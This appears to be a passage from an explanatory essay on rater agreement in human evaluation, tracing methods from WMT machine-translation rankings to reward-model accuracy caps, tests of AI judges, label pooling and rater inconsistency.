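Hopkins and May built a statistical model that separates a system's ability from the luck of individual comparisons. Each system has an average ability, and the quality of each translation varies around it. The rater perceives that quality with some error and calls a tie if the perceived difference between two translations is within a threshold. In their example, a weak system's translation has a quality of −0.30, which the rater perceives as −0.42. A better system's translation has a quality of 0.20, which the rater perceives as 0.35. The perceived difference of 0.77 exceeds the threshold of 0.5, so the rater picks the better system.

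They judged models by how well they predicted comparisons that the models had not seen, so researchers could choose between ranking methods without relying on intuition. Their model learned nearly as much from about 1,000 comparisons as from several thousand. It also worked well with unfiltered labels from crowdworkers, who agreed with each other 46.6% of the time, compared with 65.8% for experts. The model scored the top three systems, including the one that had won every contest but come third, so closely that any order among them was arbitrary.

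The 1,000 comparisons give a rough estimate of each system's ability, which is enough to predict most outcomes. Proving that one system is better than a close rival takes far more data, which is why Koehn's figures are so much higher. Koehn estimated that separating 70% of the pairs among 15 typical systems would take about 40,000 comparisons, and separating 90% would take 350,000.

*Efficient Elicitation of Annotations for Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Sakaguchi, Post and Van Durme, 2014) further reduced the number of judgments needed by adapting TrueSkill, a method Microsoft developed to rate players on Xbox Live. TrueSkill estimates each system's ability and how uncertain that estimate is. An unexpected result changes the estimates more than an expected one. The method can also request comparisons between systems that seem evenly matched, where a new label is most informative.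 It ranked 13 French–English systems in the same order after 1,000 comparisons as after 25,000, although it needed the larger number to divide them into clear groups. WMT used TrueSkill for its official rankings from 2014 to 2016.

Even so, the model predicted only 49.7% of individual labels correctly, with ties as a third possible outcome. It used only the identities of the two systems being compared, not their translations. Sakaguchi and colleagues calculated that no model with only that information could exceed 52.5%. The ranking was therefore nearly as good as possible, but it was little help in predicting which translation of a particular sentence a person would prefer.

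### From rankings to scores and marked errors

Rankings show which system is better but not whether either is good. In direct assessment, which WMT tried alongside ranking in 2016, a rater sees one translation next to the reference and scores from 0 to 100 how well it expresses the same meaning. Graham (2016), in *Direct Assessment*, argued for using it without ranking. Direct assessment results correlated highly with the rankings and took an estimated 2.5 hours of rating per system, compared with about eight for ranking.

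According to Machine Translate's online reference page *Human evaluation metrics*, WMT has based its main results on standardized scores since 2017. Analysts subtract each rater's average from that rater's scores and divide by that rater's standard deviation, so a harsh rater or one who uses the whole scale doesn't distort the results. The change didn't show that raters agreed more, because ordinary kappa doesn't suit a 100-point scale and the new scores can't be compared with the old kappas.

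By 2020 the best systems were good enough that crowdworkers struggled to distinguish their output from human translations. Researchers at Google had professional translators mark every error and classify it by type and severity, a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). A major error typically counts five times as much as a minor one. For two language pairs from that year's contest, the professionals ranked the translations considerably differently from the crowdworkers and put human translations clearly ahead of the machines. The crowdworkers' average scores were precise, but they didn't capture differences in quality that crowdworkers couldn't notice.

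Professionals often disagree about exactly which words are wrong or what to call an error. This matters less when ranking translation systems, since each system's total comes from hundreds of passages. But the scheme is slow and expensive, so in 2024 WMT adopted a compromise called error span annotation. Raters highlight minor and major errors without naming their type, then score the whole translation from 0 to 100. WMT also used this method for most language pairs in 2025.

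Machine translation evaluation has also returned to direct comparison. Professionals who mark errors in two translations side by side tend to agree more than those who see one at a time, and the ranking of systems stays much the same.

### Does the precedent apply to preference data?

The lesson applies almost directly to comparing AI models. A leaderboard built from human votes has the same structure as a WMT contest, with many prompts, few labels per prompt and one score per model. A low kappa means the leaderboard needs more votes, especially to separate the top models.

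In both cases, averaging does not remove a preference that raters share. Bojar and colleagues describe an experiment in which people read machine-translated texts and answered questions about them. CU-Tecto did best, although it had come fourth in the official ranking. When a small group ranked translations of the same texts, it again came near the bottom. People could evidently learn the most from translations that they didn't like best, and more rankings would not have revealed this.

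Training a reward model is a different problem, because the model has to judge particular responses. The two responses being compared often come from the same assistant, so the model can't rely on knowing which system is usually better. The 2013 translation data show roughly how much that knowledge misses. Predictions based only on which system was usually better could be right at most 52.5% of the time, while two researchers who read the same translations agreed about 61% of the time, assuming chance agreement of 0.35. A reward model has to learn what those researchers saw in the sentences, which a ranking of systems averages out.

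One solution would be to average many labels of the same pair. Starting from WMT's kappa of 0.36, the Spearman-Brown formula gives about 16 labels per pair to reach a reliability of 0.9. Few developers would pay for that many, and they may not need to, because a reward model also learns from similar pairs. A model trained on thousands of pairs where one response is vague and the other specific can learn which kind people prefer, even if many of the labels are wrong.

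How well this works depends on how often a feature appears. In a dataset of 40,000 pairs, the responses might differ in how specific they are in 20,000 pairs, and exactly one response might cite an invented source in only 40. If raters choose the better response 55% of the time in both groups, the majority of labels will almost certainly favor the specific responses, but there is about a one in four chance that it will favor the invented sources. Reducing that risk to 5% would take about 230 more pairs in which exactly one response cites an invented source. Finding that many by random sampling would mean labeling about 230,000 more pairs.

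## What does an agreement figure say about labels and models?

The agreement rate between raters limits how well any model can predict their labels. It does not show whether the labels are right, and it is easy to misread when comparing an AI judge with people.

### How accurate can a reward model be?

Developers usually test a reward model by counting how often it gives the higher score to the response that a rater chose. A model that knows nothing about the individual rater can do no better than to favor the response that most people prefer. Let x be the share of people who prefer that response, minus one half. If 70% prefer it, x is 0.2 and the prediction is right 70% of the time. Averaged over all pairs, the best possible accuracy b and the agreement rate a between two raters are

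$$b = \tfrac{1}{2} + \overline{x} \qquad\qquad a = \tfrac{1}{2} + 2\,\overline{x^2}$$

Since x is never more than one half, 2x² is never more than x, so b is at least a. The square of an average also never exceeds the average of the squares, which gives an upper limit:

$$a \;\le\; b \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{a - \tfrac{1}{2}}{2}}$$

| Agreement between two raters | Best accuracy if every pair is unanimous or evenly split | Best accuracy if all pairs are equally hard |
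|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 72% |
| 70% | 70% | 82% |
| 80% | 80% | 89% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% |

On the chance-corrected scale, the range runs from kappa to the square root of kappa.

InstructGPT's training raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so the best possible accuracy on their labels is between 73% and 84%. If the gaps in quality between responses follow a normal distribution, it is about 80%. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models reached 72.4% on raters from the training groups and 69.6% on raters from the held-out group. If the best possible accuracy is 80%, about 20 of the 28 points of error on the training groups would be unavoidable and 8 would come from the model. If it is 73%, the model would have almost no room to improve. The agreement rate alone isn't enough to tell which limit is closer to the truth.

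This comparison assumes that the pairs behind the agreement rate are about as hard as those in the accuracy test, that the model did not train on the test pairs, and that the raters worked independently. Ties must also be treated the same way in both figures, but Ouyang and colleagues dropped ties before training and don't say how they counted them in the 72.6% agreement rate. If they counted it as a disagreement when one rater marked a tie and another picked a winner, the true cap is higher.

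The cap on accuracy also applies only to a model that isn't given the rater's identity. If half the raters always prefer the longer response and half always prefer the shorter one, an ordinary reward model can't predict their choices better than chance, but a model given each rater's preference could predict every one.

Collecting many votes per pair narrows the range. *Predicting ConceptNet Path Quality Using Crowdsourced Assessments of Naturalness* (2019) collected 16 votes per question on which of two chains of linked concepts was more natural. Always picking the majority's choice would match 70.1% of the votes. The study's model agreed with the majority on every question where the split was 14 to 2 or wider, so its errors fell where people were more divided.

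A cap calculated this way is somewhat too high, because the same votes are used to pick the popular answer and to score it. If 16 people voted by coin flip, the majority's choice would match about 60% of their votes, and with five people it would match 69%. This bias affects *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of preferences between AI-generated graphic designs with five raters per pair. It gives 74.1% as the accuracy of one rater against the majority of the other four, but its formula divides the majority's vote count by five, so each rater's own vote counts toward the majority. An average of 74.1% means two raters agreed on only 54% to 61% of pairs.

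*TASTE* makes one sensible use of its caps, treating any model accuracy above 78% as a probable sign of leaked test data or mismatched labels. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) has a similar check and avoids reusing votes by splitting each item's raters into two groups, estimating the cap from one and testing the model on the other. This split can err in the opposite direction, since half a panel may favor the less popular answer by chance.

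### Does an AI judge that outscores people judge better?

The limits for a reward model also apply to an AI judge. Two humans agreed on 81% of MT-Bench votes without ties, so a judge who always picked the more popular answer should have agreed with a human between 81% and 89% of the time. GPT-4's 85% is in the middle of that range, which suggests that it predicted a person's vote slightly better than another person did. That makes it useful for estimating average opinion, but isn't evidence of better judgment.

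A judge can match the human agreement rate while making mistakes that few people would make. In the earlier example, where 40% of pairs are clear, two people agree 67% of the time. Suppose a judge picks the response that 95% of people reject on 18 of every 100 clear pairs, and picks the popular response on all other pairs. That judge would also agree with a random person 67% of the time, though a typical person would pick the unpopular response on only five of every 100 clear pairs.

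The MT-Bench comparison also gave GPT-4 an advantage over the humans. The researchers showed it each pair in both orders and counted a changed verdict as a tie. Leaving out ties therefore removed the comparisons on which GPT-4 contradicted itself, but nobody checked the humans for the same inconsistency. With ties included, GPT-4's lead on the first turn shrinks to three percentage points, 66% against 63%.

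*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* acknowledges that the comparison can understate human performance and adds a second one. With ties excluded, human votes matched the human majority 90% of the time on the first turn, and GPT-4's votes matched it 85% of the time. This second comparison favors the humans, because each person's own vote counts toward the majority.

The researchers also showed people GPT-4's reasoning when GPT-4 disagreed with them. People called the reasoning reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. The study had no comparison group that read an argument written by another person, so GPT-4 may have been right or merely persuasive.

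Some researchers still read such figures as a sign of higher quality. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts agreed with one another on 92.6% of two-option annotations and with an AI pipeline on 95.7%. The study describes the pipeline's quality as slightly above the level of agreement among the experts. But at that level of expert agreement, a pipeline that always gave the most popular answer should agree with the experts on between 92.6% and 96.2% of annotations.

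### Fairer tests of AI judges

A fairer test compares the judge and a person against the same third parties, as He and colleagues did by holding out one human at a time. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this idea into a formal procedure:

1. Set one rater aside.
2. On each item, check whether the AI or the absent rater agrees more with the remaining raters.
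3. Test whether the AI does at least as well as the absent rater, with an allowance because AI labels are cheaper. The allowance is 10 percentage points against crowdworkers and 20 against experts.
4. Repeat this for every rater. The AI passes if it holds its own against at least half of them.

Six models took the test on ten datasets. On nine datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompting. None passed on MT-Bench with a plain prompt, even with the 20-point allowance. That failure is weak evidence against the models. The test used 120 items with about two labels each, so an absent rater's label could usually be compared with only one other person's, which makes the result noisy.

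Calderon and colleagues also prove that the ideal judge under their test matches the majority vote on every item. Their procedure removes the unfair advantage of the MT-Bench comparison, but a judge still scores better by predicting the majority opinion.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the approach to datasets where different people labeled different items, as in most preference data. The method draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the AI's label and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. After repeating this on many random samples, the researchers pass the AI if they can be confident that the swap increases disagreement by less than 10%. Of 201 combinations of model and dataset, 71 passed with step-by-step prompting and 95 passed with the best prompt for each combination.

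On MultiPref, replacing one of three human labels with Gemini 3.1 Pro's raised alpha from 0.28 to 0.33, while using Llama 3.1 8B's lowered it to 0.12. Two of the three pairs of labels in a mixed panel include the AI's label, so 0.33 implies an alpha of about 0.36 between Gemini and a person. This is higher than the 0.28 between two people, as you would expect if Gemini predicts popular opinion well.

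The same arithmetic shows that the test is lenient. On MultiPref, disagreement is 0.72, so alpha can fall by 0.07 before the AI fails. Given enough items, a model whose coefficient with people is only 0.18 could pass. The problem is worse when people barely agree. Human alpha was between 0.01 and 0.12 on five of the datasets, which covered images, video and speech. In simulations, an AI that labeled at random began to pass when human alpha was below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when it is 0.2 or above.

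For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) and 13 models each used written rules to classify 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. Recent models agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another, and the models disagreed most on texts that also divided the humans. Clearer instructions raised agreement among humans and between humans and models. The researchers conclude that a human label shouldn't automatically take precedence when a person and a model disagree.

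That conclusion is reasonable when people and models apply the same rules, although they could share a misreading. It applies less well to preference data, because a person has an authority about which answer they prefer that a model doesn't have.

### What pooling labels can fix

Suppose 70% of people prefer response A. Three independent raters all choose A with probability 0.7³, or 0.343, and exactly two do with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 0.441. Their majority vote therefore favors A 78% of the time.

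| Share preferring the popular response | Majority of three favors it | Majority of five | Majority of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 73% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 90% |
| 80% | 90% | 94% | 98% |
| 95% | 99% | 99.9% | nearly 100% |

In the dataset with 40% clear pairs, a single label matches the popular response 74% of the time, and a majority of three labels matches it 79% of the time. When Stiennon and colleagues pooled three labels, agreement with researchers rose by a similar amount, from 72% to 77%. A developer with a budget for 30,000 labels must choose between labeling 30,000 pairs at 74% accuracy and 10,000 pairs at 79%. Pooling also raises a reward model's measured accuracy without improving the model. A reward model that always ranks the popular response higher scores 74% against single labels and 79% against majority votes on the same pairs.

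Averages of graded scores keep more information than majority votes. In the 2026 search study by Schmidt and colleagues, alpha was 0.571 for one annotator's relevance grade, but reliability was 0.802 for the average of about three annotators' grades. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts 0.80. The annotators graded documents rather than comparing them, but the same calculation applies to strength ratings if raters' errors are independent.

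The correlation between a model's scores and the average of several ratings can't exceed the square root of that average's reliability, apart from sampling error. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), a single rating of an image had a reliability of only 0.138. Images had a mean of 7.4 ratings each, which raises the reliability of the averaged rating to 0.54 and caps the correlation at 0.74. The study's model reached a correlation of 0.26, so noisy ratings explain only part of its poor result.

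Pooling votes works when raters broadly agree and make independent mistakes. It helps little when they want different things. If 60% of users want a short answer and 40% want a long one, a majority vote of 101 raters will favor the short answer about 98% of the time. A second panel would almost always produce the same label, but an assistant trained on it will still give 40% of users an answer they don't want. If users are evenly divided, two panels will reach the same majority only half the time, however large they are.

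Tests of AI judges have the same limitation. When Omar and colleagues simulated a large and a small group with different views, an AI that copied the larger group usually passed. They suggest testing each group separately or, if nobody recorded the groups, using a stricter test that an AI also fails if it makes the panel agree too much.

### High agreement, poor labels

Raters told to choose the longer response every time would agree almost perfectly. Nakamura and colleagues describe a similar problem in text analysis, where anyone can repeat a keyword count but the count may miss the concept researchers want to measure.

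Judges can agree because they share a bias toward length. The MT-Bench researchers took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the list without adding information, and inserted the reworded list before the original. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded answer in 21 of the 23 cases, while GPT-4 preferred it in only two. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 must therefore have agreed with each other on at least 19 cases, or 83%. If the researchers had randomized which side each answer appeared on and coded choices as left or right, kappa for these two judges would have been about 0.65 or more.

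A similar failure occurs when nobody checks the facts. GPT-4 accepted wrong answers to math questions in 14 of 20 trials, including some questions it could solve. When it first worked out its own answer and was then given that answer as a reference, it made the mistake in only 3. People can also reward confident detail without checking it, and HH's preference model seemed to have learned to do the same from its raters.

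In the SummEval dataset, five crowdworkers and three experts scored summaries of news articles for factual consistency, coherence, fluency and relevance. Haldar and Hockenmaier calculated an alpha of 0.48 to 0.51 among the crowdworkers on each quality. Alpha between crowdworkers and experts was never above 0.247. The experts' alpha among themselves for factual consistency was 0.798, so alpha between the two groups on that quality should have been about 0.6 if they had shared a standard.

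In their first round, the experts agreed with each other less than the crowdworkers did, with a reported kappa of 0.413 compared with 0.492. The experts reached 0.713 only after a second round. A researcher who chose between the groups by first-round agreement would have picked the crowdworkers. Experts can be wrong too, but the two groups agreed so little with each other that at least one was probably not measuring what the researchers intended.

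A narrow pool of raters can hide this problem because people outside the pool, who might disagree, aren't asked. InstructGPT's separate group of raters came from the same vendors as the first, so the two groups' similar preferences are weak evidence of how other people would choose.

Removing hard cases, as HelpSteer2's filters did, makes both the models and the labels look better. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) collected five human labels for each turn of a conversation and found that AI judges performed much better where people agreed more. All five people agreed on only about a quarter of the items. In the dataset with 40% clear pairs, removing every close pair would raise the best possible model accuracy from 74% to 95%.

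### Raters who contradict themselves

Agreement between people also doesn't show whether each person's opinion is stable. Ghafouri and colleagues searched two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, for people who had rated very similar content more than once. Participants scored AI responses in PRISM and the harmfulness of prompts in PluriHarms. The researchers called two scores inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale.

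| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent pairs of scores | 136 of 683 (20%) | 240 of 673 (36%) |
| Inconsistency rate of the median rater | 56% | 37% |
| Average difference | 23.7 points | 16.3 points |

The two PRISM percentages probably differ so much because a few people supplied many of the consistent pairs. The median may also be based on very few pairs per person.

In 44 of the PRISM cases, the prompt, response and model were identical. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that 25 of these involved content, such as a greeting, too trivial for anyone to have a real preference about. In another 14, the rater seemed to have formed an opinion on the spot. One person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 points on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers inferred these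 causes from the content without asking the raters.

PluriHarms had no exact repeats, so it compared scores for prompts with the same meaning but different wording. The scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of these comparisons. One person rated a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 for harm and rated a reworded version 0.

Less consistent raters also gave lower harm scores, with a correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and average score. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency is a systematic bias rather than random noise. But part of the correlation may come from the scale, because someone who scores nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing inconsistent raters would then favor people who use the top of the scale, which could explain some of the 18.6% of majority verdicts that flipped.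 The researchers say it is unknown whether such filtering improves a reward model.

These are scores, and comparison labels may be more stable, because a rater in a generous mood who adds 20 points to both responses still prefers the same one. Repeat labels are still worth collecting, but a person who always reads "helpful" in a way the developer didn't intend will pass every consistency check.

### How to read a reported figure

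1. Find out who is being compared. Agreement between two raters, with a majority and with a researcher are different quantities. Check whether the team hired or dismissed raters for how well they agreed.
2. Check which pairs the raters judged. A random sample of the dataset is best. Training examples, disputed items and contests between unequal models can all shift the figure.
3. Look for the share of ties and the rule for scoring a tie against a winner.
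4. Look for the figure before filtering. If only the filtered figure is available, treat it as a description of the pairs and labels that survived.
5. Identify the coefficient, its weights and whether the analyst coded choices by side or by model. For two evenly used options, convert an unweighted kappa to raw agreement.
6. Work out the interval. For 70% agreement on 300 independent pairs, it is about 5 points either way, and wider if the same prompts or raters recur.
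7. Calculate the range for the best possible accuracy and compare the model with it. A model below the raters' own agreement rate could still improve. A model within the range may or may not be at its limit. If it is above the range by more than sampling error, look for leaked test data, easier test pairs or a score based on pooled labels before concluding that it is better than people.
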